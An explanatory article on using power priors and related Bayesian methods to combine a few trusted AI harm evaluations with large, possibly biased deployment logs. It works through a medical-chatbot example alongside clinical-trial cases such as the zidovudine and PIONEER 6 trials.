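# Combining scarce trusted AI evaluations with abundant deployment logs: power priors and the choice of discount factor

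## Estimating a rare harm from few trusted tests and many logs

A power prior is a statistical method for combining a small data set that an analyst trusts with a larger one that the analyst trusts less. Each record in the larger set counts as a fraction of a trusted record. Biostatisticians developed the method for medical research, where a new study with a few dozen patients can often draw on older, larger studies of similar treatments.

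Developers of language models have similar data. Their trusted evaluations are small sets of test runs whose sampling and labelling they control, so the error is mostly chance. Their deployment logs are much larger sets of records of real use, in which nobody controlled who the users were, what they asked or how the harmful cases were labelled. A subgroup harm rate is the share of a defined group's interactions in which a defined harm occurs. Neither source alone is a good guide to this rate, because the evaluations contain too few harms and the logs may be biased by an unknown amount.

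Rare harms matter because deployed models answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, answering a million queries a day, produces about one harmful output daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. Tests can also miss a harm that is fairly common within a small group, because a test of ordinary size will include few members of that group.

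### The target

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model, the way testers try to draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling scheme. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. The first step is therefore to write down which model, users, harm and period the estimate should cover.

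The developer of a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines might want to know how often the current version gives a dangerous dose, as a share of conversations with people who write in Welsh, over the three months after release. Logs from the previous version fall outside this target, and answers that are useless but safe don't count as harm. The old logs may still be informative about the target, but anyone who uses them has to argue that they are relevant.

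The definition must also specify what counts as one case. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, and responses are what users receive. Correct figures for the same model can differ greatly depending on what they measure. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When asked once and set to pick its most likely words, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer.

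Even a trusted evaluation is trustworthy only for a particular population of prompts. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that the two may differ meaningfully. Kaur makes the stronger argument that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless some assumption links the two. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and real attackers may well write prompts like those in the benchmarks, but it shows that a developer can control how test prompts are sampled and still draw them from the wrong population.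 The calculations below assume that the developer's test conversations resemble what the Welsh-speaking users will ask.

### Two harms in 400 runs

Suppose the developer runs 400 trusted conversations for this group, and pharmacists read every answer and find 2 harms, a rate of 0.5%. The log holds 100,000 conversations from the same group. The developer's flagging process, which combines user reports with an automatic classifier, marked 900 of them as harmful, a rate of 0.9%.

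A developer may stop at 400 test conversations because more are hard to find or expensive to label. If the group supplies one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of all traffic would need 400,000 conversations to include 400 from the group. The developer can write test cases for the group directly, but then expert labelling becomes the main cost. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised test sets with high-quality labels often hold only tens to hundreds of items per task. Their examples include a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2023) describe a similar problem in medicine in *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood*. Randomised trials are often too small to support conclusions about the less common subgroups of patients, and for a disease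 such as male breast cancer it may be impossible to recruit enough patients for a trial.

When a harm is rare, the relative chance error of its estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harms observed, so an estimate based on two harms has a relative error of about 70%. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 harms, or 20,000 runs at a rate of 0.5%. Comparing two models also takes many runs. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. Even finding no harms in 520 prompts leaves a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate.

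The usual textbook error bar, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable here. For 2 harms in 400, it runs from −0.19% to 1.19%, but a harm rate can't be negative. With no harms observed, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Intervals from the simple Bayesian model described below performed well.

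The number of test runs may need to be reduced before it enters these calculations, because runs often come in families built from the same scenario or template, and runs within a family tend to succeed or fail together. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 400 runs came from 40 scenarios with ten variants each, and ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 1.9 and the 400 runs would carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The log needs the same correction if a few heavy users account for many conversations. The rest of the example treats all runs and records as independent, which overstates how much information both sources contain.

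### From prior to posterior

Bayesian analysis has three parts, and the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives plain definitions of them. The prior is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the study. The likelihood links possible values of that quantity to the data that the study produced. The posterior is the updated distribution, which Bayes' theorem obtains by multiplying the other two:

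posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, the analyst rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

Let p be the unknown chance of harm in each run. The likelihood of 2 harms and 398 harmless runs is then proportional to p² × (1 − p)³⁹⁸. A convenient prior for p is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Because the prior and likelihood have the same form, multiplying them only adds exponents. The posterior is therefore another Beta distribution, with the number of harms added to a and the number of harmless runs added to b. Its mean is a/(a + b), using the updated values. Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial model.

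The example starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice called the Jeffreys prior, which carries about as much weight as a single run split evenly between harm and no harm. Adding the trusted data gives Beta(2.5, 398.5), which has a mean of 0.62%, a standard deviation of 0.39 percentage points, and 95% of its probability between 0.10% and 1.59%. Bowyer and colleagues start instead from Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely and would give a mean of 0.75%. With only two harms, even a supposedly neutral prior noticeably affects the estimate, so the objection that borrowing from a log brings in assumptions also applies to estimates that don't borrow.

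### Letting the log count for less

The power prior adds the log to this calculation with an exponent on its likelihood:

posterior ∝ L(trusted) × L(log)^η × prior

L is the likelihood, and η (eta) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The log has no effect when η = 0, and each log record counts as much as a trusted run when η = 1. Lin and colleagues call this formula the "power likelihood" and use it to combine a clinical trial with health records. Other papers write the exponent as a₀, α or δ.

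*Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) sets out the method in general form. One of its motivating examples resembles the rare-harm problem. Four of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a certain tumour, and none of the 50 unexposed animals do. On those numbers alone, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). But if the tumour almost never appeared in unexposed animals in many earlier experiments, an analysis that includes those experiments can find the difference significant. The exponent can reduce the weight given to the earlier experiments, because they may differ from the current one or may be so much larger that they would dominate the result.

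An exponent does the job because Bayesian analysis adds independent records by multiplying their likelihoods. If every record's factor carries the exponent 0.01, a hundred identical records together contribute as much as one trusted run. In the Beta-binomial model the likelihood of the log becomes p^(900η) × (1 − p)^(99,100η), which is to say that the log contributes 900η harms and 99,100η harmless runs. The posterior is therefore

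Beta(0.5 + 2 + 900η, 0.5 + 398 + 99,100η).

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) applies the same rule to a planned trial in 40 children that borrows from a trial in 40 adults, 12 of whom responded to treatment. At half weight, the adult data add 6 responders and 14 non-responders to the prior for the children's trial.

The borrowed sample size is η times the number of log records. *hdbayes* (Alt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the number of observations that the prior is worth, and *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cautions that in general it is an approximation. It is often easier to think about than η. With 100,000 records, a discount factor of 0.01 gives the log the weight of 1,000 trusted runs, more than twice the number the developer has, even though 0.01 sounds like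 near-total distrust. An η of 0.004 would give the log the same weight as the developer's 400 trusted runs.

| Discount factor η | Borrowed sample size | Posterior mean | Standard deviation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62% | 0.39 | 0.10% to 1.59% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.82% | 0.24 | 0.42% to 1.36% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.90% | 0.03 | 0.84% to 0.96% |

Full pooling, in the last row, is dangerous because its interval is about twelve times narrower than the first row's, yet almost none of the information in it comes from the trusted runs. It would have given an estimate of 0.897% if the pharmacists had found no harms in the 400 runs, and 0.917% if they had found 20, a rate of 5%. Similarly, the FDA says that when children's trials borrow from adult trials without a discount, the adult data would often overwhelm the children's data, whatever the children's results were.

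With η = 1, the formula doesn't allow for a gap between the log's rate and the target rate, so the interval is narrow whether or not the log is right. The pooled posterior is centred on 0.90% with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. This is an excellent estimate if the target rate is 0.9%, but if the target rate is 0.5%, the truth lies more than 13 standard deviations from the centre.

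Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues prove a related result, that borrowing outside data gains nothing in standard tests with strict control of false positives. In their example, analysts using only the children's trial need at least 13 responders out of 40 to declare that the treatment beats a 20% response rate. A treatment with a true rate of exactly 20% would pass by chance 4.3% of the time. With the adult data at half weight, 12 responders are enough, but the chance of a false positive rises to 8.8%. Tightening the rule to bring that error back down returns the threshold to 13, the same as without borrowing. This happens because the outside data are already fixed when the trial begins, so borrowing can only change the number of responders required. The three statisticians still think borrowing can be useful. If the outside data are close to the truth, the final decision is more likely to be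 correct. But that benefit depends on the data being relevant, which no choice of formula can ensure.

### Chance error and bias

A log's rate differs from the target rate because of chance error and bias. Chance error comes from having a limited number of records, and it shrinks with the square root of that number. Collecting more records does not remove bias. Lin and colleagues note that in health records, the lack of random assignment introduces a bias that no sample size eliminates.

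In an invented but realistic case, a log can give a rate of 0.9% when the target rate is 0.5%. Suppose the flagging process catches 80% of real harms and also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 200. The expected share of flagged conversations is then 0.8 × 0.5% plus 0.005 × 99.5%, or 0.90%, and most of those flags are false alarms. The standard error of the log's rate is 0.30 percentage points with 1,000 records, 0.03 with 100,000, and 0.003 with ten million. More records shrink the standard error but leave the bias at 0.4 points.

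The usual way to put the two errors on one scale is the mean squared error:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

If the target rate is 0.5%, the observed rate in 400 unbiased trusted runs has a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 0.35 points, all of it due to chance. For the log of 100,000 records, the typical error is 0.40 points, nearly all of it due to bias. The log would therefore give a slightly less accurate estimate, despite being 250 times larger. If its bias were 0.1 points, it would give a much more accurate one. Which source is more accurate depends on the size of the bias, which the developer does not know.

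The gap of 0.4 points between the log's rate of 0.9% and the trusted rate of 0.5% is weak evidence of bias, because the trusted rate has a standard error of about 0.35 points. In 400 runs, we would see two harms or fewer about 30% of the time if the target rate were 0.9%, as in the log, and two or more about 19% of the time if it were 0.2%. Lin and colleagues raise this problem against a popular procedure that pools two sources whenever a statistical test fails to find a difference between them. With a small trial, the test seldom finds a difference, so the procedure can pool biased data.

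The discount factor does not correct the bias either. A smaller η spreads out the log's contribution but leaves it centred on 0.9%. Ibrahim and Chen show that, for large data sets, the exponent multiplies the precision (one over the variance) of the log's contribution by η without moving its centre, so the standard deviation is divided by the square root of η. At η = 0.01, the log's standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 0.30 percentage points. In effect, the analyst treats a possible bias as extra chance error, which is crude but defensible. With a true rate of 0.5% and a log centred on 0.9%, the estimate at η = 0.01 would be too high by about 0.32 points on average, with a stated standard deviation of 0.24. At η = 1 it would be too high by 0.40, with a stated standard deviation of 0.03. The discounted estimate is still wrong, but its interval is wide enough to give some warning. Where there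 is reliable evidence about the size of the bias, the FDA mentions the option of including the bias in the model as a separate quantity.

Judging how large the bias might be starts with how the log came about. For outside data in drug trials, the FDA's list of things to examine includes differences in population and in measurement, the age of the data, and changes in practice since their collection. For a deployment log the main sources of bias are these:

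- **Who chose the model.** If users picked the model themselves, whatever led them to it may also affect their chance of harm, a problem known as hidden confounding.
- **Who reported.** Where flags depend on users, the log over-represents the people and the outcomes that prompt a report, which is self-selection into reporting.
- **Who is in the log.** People who opted out of data collection, or who gave up after one bad answer, belong to the target group but may hardly appear.
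- **How the cases got their labels.** A classifier or a hurried reviewer may apply a looser or stricter definition of harm than the pharmacists did.

Labelling is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the developer can have experts relabel a random sample of the log and measure the error. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library that uses a small set of trusted labels to adjust a large set of less trusted ones. It also warns that a valid confidence interval for a biased or badly chosen metric is still uninformative about the underlying harm. Even perfect labels on all 100,000 conversations would describe only the people in the log.

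## AIDS drug trials and the first ways of setting the discount

Medical statisticians first had to choose η when they used an old clinical trial to make the results of a new one more precise. Their usual example is a pair of trials of zidovudine (AZT), an early HIV drug. The older trial, ACTG 019, compared zidovudine with a placebo in people with HIV who had no symptoms and fewer than 500 CD4 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood. The newer one, ACTG 036, made the same comparison in people with HIV who also had haemophilia. In both, the outcome was whether the patient died or developed AIDS or AIDS-related complex, an earlier stage of the disease. Ibrahim and Chen used 823 patients from ACTG 019 as historical data for the 183 in ACTG 036.

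Alt and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each trial, in which a negative treatment coefficient means fewer bad outcomes on the drug and zero means no effect. The older trial, ACTG 019, found a benefit, with a 95% interval for this coefficient from −1.36 to −0.16. In the newer trial, ACTG 036, the interval ran from −1.58 to 1.32, so by itself that trial is compatible with anything from a large benefit to serious harm.

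### Fixing η, then letting it vary

The simplest approach is to fix η in advance and repeat the analysis with other values, usually including 0 and 1, to see whether the conclusion changes. Alt and colleagues fixed η at half the ratio of the new sample size to the old, which is 0.11 here and makes the older trial count as about 92 patients. Under this rule, the older trial counts as half as many patients as the new one, however large it is, so it cannot outweigh the new data. The estimated coefficient was −0.48, with an interval from −1.62 to 0.59.

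For the Welsh-speaking users, the same rule gives η = 0.002. The log of 100,000 conversations then counts as 200 trusted runs, and the estimated harm rate is 0.72% with a standard deviation of 0.34 percentage points. This discount is cautious, but the rule uses only the sizes of the two data sets, so a carefully sampled log and a set of complaints of the same size would get the same η.

Ibrahim and Chen also gave η a prior distribution, usually a Beta, so that the data could help set it. They advise against relying on any single prior for η, and tried five on the zidovudine trials. Their coefficients are on a different scale from those above, apparently because the two teams coded treatment differently.

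| Prior for η | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Borrowed sample size | Treatment coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 16 | −0.12 | −0.82 to 0.57 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 74 | −0.22 | −0.82 to 0.36 |
| Beta(30, 30) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 107 | −0.26 | −0.81 to 0.29 |
| Beta(50, 1) | 0.98 | 0.26 | 214 | −0.31 | −0.77 to 0.14 |
| Beta(100, 1) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 436 | −0.36 | −0.72 to −0.01 |

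Ibrahim and Chen were reassured that moderate changes to the prior hardly moved the intervals. But the coefficient triples across the whole table, and the interval excludes zero only in the last row, where the older trial is given the weight of more than twice as many patients as the newer trial enrolled. The conclusion about zidovudine for people with haemophilia therefore depends on how much the analyst trusts the older trial.

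The first three rows are also strange. Each prior is centred on 0.50, yet η ends up between 0.02 and 0.13, low enough to suggest a serious conflict between the two trials, even though the newer trial's interval contains the whole of the older one's. The low values come mainly from a flaw in the formula.

### The missing constant

With a fixed η, the constant in front of the power prior doesn't matter because the final rescaling removes it, but it does matter once η can vary. Let C(η) be the total area under L(log)^η × prior. The likelihood of a large data set is a product of many probabilities below 1, so it is tiny, and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller still. C(η) therefore shrinks fast as η grows. If the analyst does not divide it out, the calculation penalises large η whether or not the two data sets agree. In the zidovudine example, the estimates by Alt and colleagues make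 C(0.05) about 340 million times smaller than C(0).

The size of the penalty even depends on how the developer enters the data. If the Welsh log is entered as 100,000 separate outcomes, η = 0.01 gets about 10²⁴ times less weight than η = 0 before anyone looks at a trusted run. If the same log is entered as a single count, 900 flags in 100,000, the likelihood includes an extra constant, the number of ways to arrange the flags, and the penalty falls to a factor of about 40. Both versions contain the same information about the harm rate, so they should lead to the same answer.

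Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, showed that this way of estimating η is inappropriate. Ye, Han and colleagues, in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, add that the historical data shift the prior for η before any new data arrive. According to *Bayesian analysis using power priors*, the resulting analysis discards the historical data in all but extreme cases.

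The remedy is to divide by C(η), which gives the normalised power prior:

posterior ∝ L(trusted) × [L(log)^η × prior ÷ C(η)] × prior for η

Alt and colleagues trace this version to a 2006 paper on water quality by Duan, Ye and Smith. In their own analysis of the zidovudine trials, the mean of η rose slightly, from 0.11 in the prior to 0.19 in the posterior, as it should when two data sets are compatible. But the 95% interval for η ran from 0.05 to 0.48, so the appropriate weight for the older trial could be anywhere from 41 to 393 patients.

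### Why one pair of data sets can't pin down η

More patients would have helped less than one might expect. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2023) examines the best possible case, in which the old and new estimates are identical and the new sample grows without limit.

Their argument is short if both estimates are roughly normal. Let σ be the standard error of the new estimate, σ₀ that of the old one, and d the gap between them. Discounting by η inflates the old estimate's variance to σ₀²/η, so the gap has a variance of σ² + σ₀²/η. With a Beta(p, q) prior,

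posterior for η ∝ Normal(d; mean 0, variance σ² + σ₀²/η) × Beta(p, q).

If d is zero, the normal density is proportional to 1/√(σ² + σ₀²/η). As the new sample grows, σ becomes negligible and the density becomes proportional to √η. Multiplying a Beta(p, q) density by √η gives Beta(p + 1/2, q), so perfect agreement adds only half a unit to one parameter and never leads to full pooling, however much data the analyst collects. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(3/2, 1), whose mean is 0.6, and the probability that η exceeds 0.9 rises only from 10% to 15%.

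Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with two trials comparing the antibiotics fidaxomicin and vancomycin, which had 629 and 535 patients. The risk ratios were 1.17 and 1.16, an unusually close replication. With a uniform prior on η, its posterior mean is still only about 0.58.

With a deployment log, the old data set is much larger than the new one, so agreement between them has even less effect. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, derive the limit as both data sets grow with a fixed ratio r of old size to new. In that limit, exact agreement multiplies the prior for η by √(rη/(rη + 1)). The Welsh log is 250 times the size of the trusted evaluation, so r = 250 and this factor is close to 1 except when η is very small. With a uniform prior, perfect agreement would raise the mean of η only from 0.500 to 0.504.

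The actual figures, 2 harms in 400 runs and 900 flags in 100,000 records, are just as uninformative about η. The probability of finding exactly two harms is 16.7% if η = 0.01 and 17.7% if η = 1, so the trusted runs can't help the developer decide whether the log should count as 1,000 runs or as 100,000. A uniform prior leaves η with a mean of about 0.5, which makes the log count as about 50,000 trusted runs. With a log this large, choosing a uniform prior is close to deciding to believe the log, even if the developer chose it because it looked neutral.

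Disagreement has a much stronger effect in large samples. Shen and colleagues prove that in generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, any fixed discrepancy between the two data sets drives η to zero as both grow. Two real sources almost never match exactly, so with enough data η usually ends up near zero, even if the discrepancy is too small to matter. A tiny fraction of an enormous log can still be a useful number of records, though. They also show that for normally distributed data, η always has more of its probability near 1 when the data sets agree than when they differ.

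The reason is that η describes how much data sets from different sources tend to differ, and a pair of data sets supplies only one difference. More patients or test runs measure that difference more precisely, but they don't show whether it was typical. Similarly, a better thermometer wouldn't help much in learning how a city's temperature varies from year to year if there were only two years of records. Pawel and colleagues also say that the unit of information here is the data set, not the sample within it.

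Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, made the link to variation between studies explicit, and used it to suggest a guide value for η. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, extended it to the case where η has a prior. Suppose the true rates in the two sources both vary around a common mean with variance v. For normal data with a single historical source, the matching discount is

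η = 1/(1 + 2v/σ₀²).

The true gap between the sources has variance 2v and is easier to think about than η. The Welsh log's rate has a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. A developer who expects logs to miss the target rate by about 0.3 points would set η at roughly 0.01, and one who expects a gap of 0.1 points would set it at about 0.08. The developer has to base the expected gap on something other than these two data sets, such as earlier products that have both a log and a good evaluation.

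Shen, Carvalho and colleagues also make the judgement about bias explicit, so others can examine it. The analyst states the largest tolerable discrepancy and describes how η should behave at that discrepancy and at none. Their procedure then finds the Beta prior that comes closest to both descriptions. Pawel and colleagues mention the more pragmatic option of picking the single value of η that makes the new data most probable. This does allow full pooling, but it would be reckless for the Welsh users. The curve is almost flat but peaks at η = 1, so the developer would count all 100,000 records in full on the basis of two harms.

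### Commensurate priors, robust mixtures and test-then-pool

Other methods describe the possible disagreement directly instead of shrinking the log's likelihood. On the zidovudine trials, Alt and colleagues got broadly similar results from them:

| Method | Treatment coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed η of 0.11 | −0.48 | −1.62 to 0.59 |
| Normalised power prior | −0.54 | −1.59 to 0.53 |
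| Commensurate prior | −0.61 | −1.54 to 0.33 |
| Robust meta-analytic-predictive prior | −0.54 | −1.56 to 0.57 |

A commensurate prior gives the new study its own coefficient and centres it on the old study's coefficient, with a precision τ that controls how far apart the two may be. In Alt and colleagues' software, the default prior for τ puts a 10% probability on values very near 200 and spreads the rest over much smaller values. On the log-odds scale, τ = 200 would keep a harm rate within about 15% of the log's rate, while τ = 3 would allow it to be three times as high. For a given τ, more records can't shrink the allowance for bias, which is useful to a developer with a huge log. But τ, like η, depends on a single observed difference. Chen and colleagues also warn that the size of τ is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of each variable.

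The robust meta-analytic-predictive prior begins with a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution. The model uses past studies to estimate how widely the rates vary and to predict the rate in a new study. A single past study provides almost no information about this variation, and Alt and colleagues caution against using a vague prior for the variation unless there are ten or more past studies. The prior is called robust because it mixes the prediction with a second, vague prior. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards whichever of the two predicted the new data better.

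This works poorly as a safeguard when harms are rare. In a simplified version for the Welsh users, with equal starting weights on the full log and the vague Jeffreys prior, two harms in 400 runs raise the weight on the log from 50% to 94%. That increase is hardly evidence that the log is unbiased. The vague prior spreads its probability over harm rates up to 100%, so it predicts two harms very badly, and even a log that is wrong by a factor of two predicts them much better.

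Test-then-pool, which Lin and colleagues criticise, is the bluntest method. The older data count in full unless a test finds a significant difference, in which case the analyst drops them. The Welsh evaluation is too small for this test to be much use. At a log rate of 0.9%, we would expect 3.6 harms in 400 runs. A two-sided test at the 5% level would reject the log only if the pharmacists found nine or more harms, and would not reject it even if they found none. If the true rate were 1.8%, twice the log's, the test would miss the difference about 70% of the time, and the developer would then report a rate near 0.9% with a very narrow interval. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues mention a 2018 proposal by Liu to set η from the p-value of such a test. This avoids the sudden jump between ignoring the log and counting it in full, but the p-value still comes from the same 400 runs.

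### Practice in 2026

Recent work selects old records more carefully before discounting them. Chen and colleagues, who reanalysed the zidovudine trials, estimated each patient's probability of belonging to the newer trial given age, race and CD4 count. They then kept only the ACTG 019 patients who closely matched someone in ACTG 036, which cut the historical data from 822 patients to 103. A developer could similarly match logged conversations to test conversations, for example by topic or length. Chen and colleagues would still discount the remaining records, because matching deals only with characteristics measured at the outset, and outcomes can change over time for other reasons, such as doctors getting better at giving a standard treatment.

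They also compared methods on two melanoma trials of the drug interferon, where the choice of method mattered more. The newer trial had 426 patients. The older one had 262 and showed a stronger treatment effect. Using a standard survival model and no borrowing, they estimated that interferon raised two-year relapse-free survival by 5.3 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to 14.5. The normalised power prior gave 8.0 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 15.7 that just excludes zero. The commensurate prior gave 5.4 points and borrowed almost nothing, partly because they had let it share only the effects of patient characteristics between the trials, not the underlying risk of relapse.

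*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) finds that methods with similar estimates can differ in how much they borrow and from which sources, and recommends reporting the amount borrowed next to every estimate. One measure Chen and colleagues use is the number of extra patients the new trial would have needed to reach the same precision without historical data. For the melanoma trials at η = 0.5, the published standard deviations imply roughly 130 extra patients, in line with half of 262.

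Chen and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians still know comparatively little about how to choose the prior for η. In the melanoma analysis, they ranked the competing priors by how well each predicted outcomes for patients left out of the fit.

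## The PIONEER 6 heart-safety trial and choosing the discount by predictive fit

Researchers can also choose η by how well the model predicts left-out patients' outcomes. Lin and colleagues based their power likelihood on this idea and tried it on insurance claims. Claims resemble a deployment log more closely than an old clinical trial does, because doctors and patients chose the treatments and the records were not designed for research.

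The trusted data came from PIONEER 6, a trial of semaglutide tablets for people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The trial enrolled 3,183 patients in 21 countries during 2017 and randomly assigned them to semaglutide or a placebo. It achieved its purpose of ruling out a large increase in major cardiovascular events (heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes), and the results suggested that the drug might prevent such events. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events on the drug with the rate on placebo, was 0.79, but its 95% interval ran from 0.57 to 1.11, so the trial could not establish a benefit. Lin and colleagues looked for the missing information in US claims instead of running a larger trial, which would be the usual next step.

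### What the trial and the claims must share

Lin and colleagues' method assumes that the trial assigned treatment at random, so that hidden differences between patients can't explain the result, and that the drug has the same effect in the trial as in the target population. It also assumes that the formula linking outcomes to treatment in the trial has the right form. They don't expect the formula to be exactly right, since all models are simplifications, but they need it to be close.

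The claims data have to meet a weaker condition, that the drug has the same effect as in the trial among people who are alike in the characteristics that alter this effect. Claims patients could have more or fewer heart attacks than trial patients on either treatment, because of their region, the period or the standard of care, as long as the drug changes the risk by the same amount.

The claims data may contain hidden confounding. For example, if doctors prescribed the newer drug mainly to patients with better access to care, and the claims don't record access, the claims would overstate the drug's benefit. The discount factor is meant to limit this bias by giving the claims less weight, so the analysis doesn't have to assume they are free of hidden confounding.

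To share only the part of the model that concerns the drug, Lin and colleagues use a "frugal parameterization", developed by Evans and Didelez. It splits the description of a patient's record into three pieces:

1. which characteristics patients have, and who gets the treatment;
2. what outcomes would follow if everyone with given characteristics took the drug, or if nobody did;
3. how closely the outcomes track the remaining characteristics.

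The trial and the claims share the second piece, and each has its own version of the other two. The claims patients can therefore be older, or more likely to get the drug when ill, without distorting the shared piece, as long as the records include the relevant characteristics. A developer could similarly let the mix of questions differ between a log and an evaluation, and share only the chance of a dangerous answer to a given kind of question.

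The formula for the posterior is the same as in the Welsh example, with the trial replacing the trusted runs and the claims replacing the log. Nikolakopoulos (2025), in *Discussing "Data fusion under weak identifiability in heterogeneous treatment effect modelling"*, considers this joint version much more flexible than a standard power prior because it can handle different sets of patient characteristics and estimate how the effect varies between patients.

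### Scoring each discount on the trial patients

Lin and colleagues try a grid of η values from 0 to 1. For each value, they compute the posterior, use it to predict the trial patients' records, and score the predictions. They then analyse the data using the η with the highest score, as if they had known that value in advance.

The score is the expected log predictive density, or ELPD:

ELPD(η) = average of log p(new trial record | trial data, claims, η)

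Here p is the probability (or, for a continuous outcome, the probability density) that the fitted model gives to what happened. A model that gave the outcome a 10% chance scores −2.3 for that patient, and one that gave it a 1% chance scores −4.6. Because the score is a logarithm, confident mistakes lower it sharply. The η with the highest ELPD also gives the predictions with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of trial records, because the two quantities differ only in sign and by a constant that doesn't depend on η.

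The definition refers to new patients, and the trial has none to spare, so the analyst has to estimate the score from the patients already enrolled. Scoring them with a model that has already seen them would be too generous. There are two common ways around this:

- **Leave-one-out cross-validation** removes one trial patient, fits the model to everyone else, scores the prediction for the missing patient and repeats this for the whole trial. Refitting thousands of times for every η would be slow, so Lin and colleagues use a shortcut that reweights a single fit to imitate each removal.
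- **The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC)** fits the model once, scores the patients it has seen and subtracts a penalty. The penalty adds up, over the trial patients, how much each one's log probability varies across the posterior. A flexible model that bends to fit individual patients pays a larger penalty.

In the simulations that Lin and colleagues ran, the two estimates were nearly always very close.

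The analyst must compute the score on the trial patients alone. The claims usually outnumber the trial patients, so a score averaged over both data sets would mostly measure how well the model predicts the claims. Full pooling tends to predict the claims best because it also reproduces their bias. With the Welsh users, 100,000 of the 100,400 scored records would come from the log. The analyst can trust a difference between treated and untreated patients only in the trial, because only the trial randomized who got the drug.

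*Semi-Modular Inference* (2020), which Lin and colleagues cite as a precedent, gives a more general reason for using an outside criterion. The power corrects Bayesian inference, so the analyst shouldn't use Bayesian inference to choose it, but could use something like prediction error on test data. The trial patients are not quite an outside test here, because they also help to fit the model. The final interval also doesn't account for the possibility that a slightly different set of trial patients might have led to a different η.

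### How much bias the score can detect

For a single quantity, such as the average effect of the drug, the pooled estimate is approximately

(trial estimate ÷ s² + η × claims estimate ÷ s₀²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + η ÷ s₀²),

where s and s₀ are the standard errors of the two estimates. Each source counts in proportion to its precision, and η scales down the precision of the claims. Lin and colleagues use a matrix version that handles all the parameters at once. It also saves a lot of computing, because they can fit the model once to each data set and recombine the two results for every η on the grid.

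As η rises, the pooled estimate moves towards the claims estimate and becomes more precise. The score tends to fall if this makes the trial patients harder to predict. Lin and colleagues prove that, in very large samples, the chosen η goes to zero if the bias stays fixed or shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size, and the estimate becomes as accurate as the trial's own. If there is no bias, or the bias shrinks at least that fast, η does not settle on any value, because all values predict almost equally well.

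The theorem gives a developer only limited reassurance. Lin and colleagues treat the two data sets as growing together, but a deployment log can grow by thousands of records a day while the evaluation stays at 400 runs. And if η goes to zero, the analyst gains nothing from the extra data. Borrowing is useful only in samples of moderate size, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

As a rough calculation, suppose the claims estimate is wrong by z standard errors of the trial's estimate. If the errors are roughly normal, the true value scores z²/2 nats higher than the biased one on the whole trial on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of z nats. The biased value therefore fits the trial better than the truth does about 31% of the time when z = 1, 16% when z = 2 and 2% when z = 4. As with test-then-pool, extra claims records don't improve these odds, because the claims are tested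 against the trial data.

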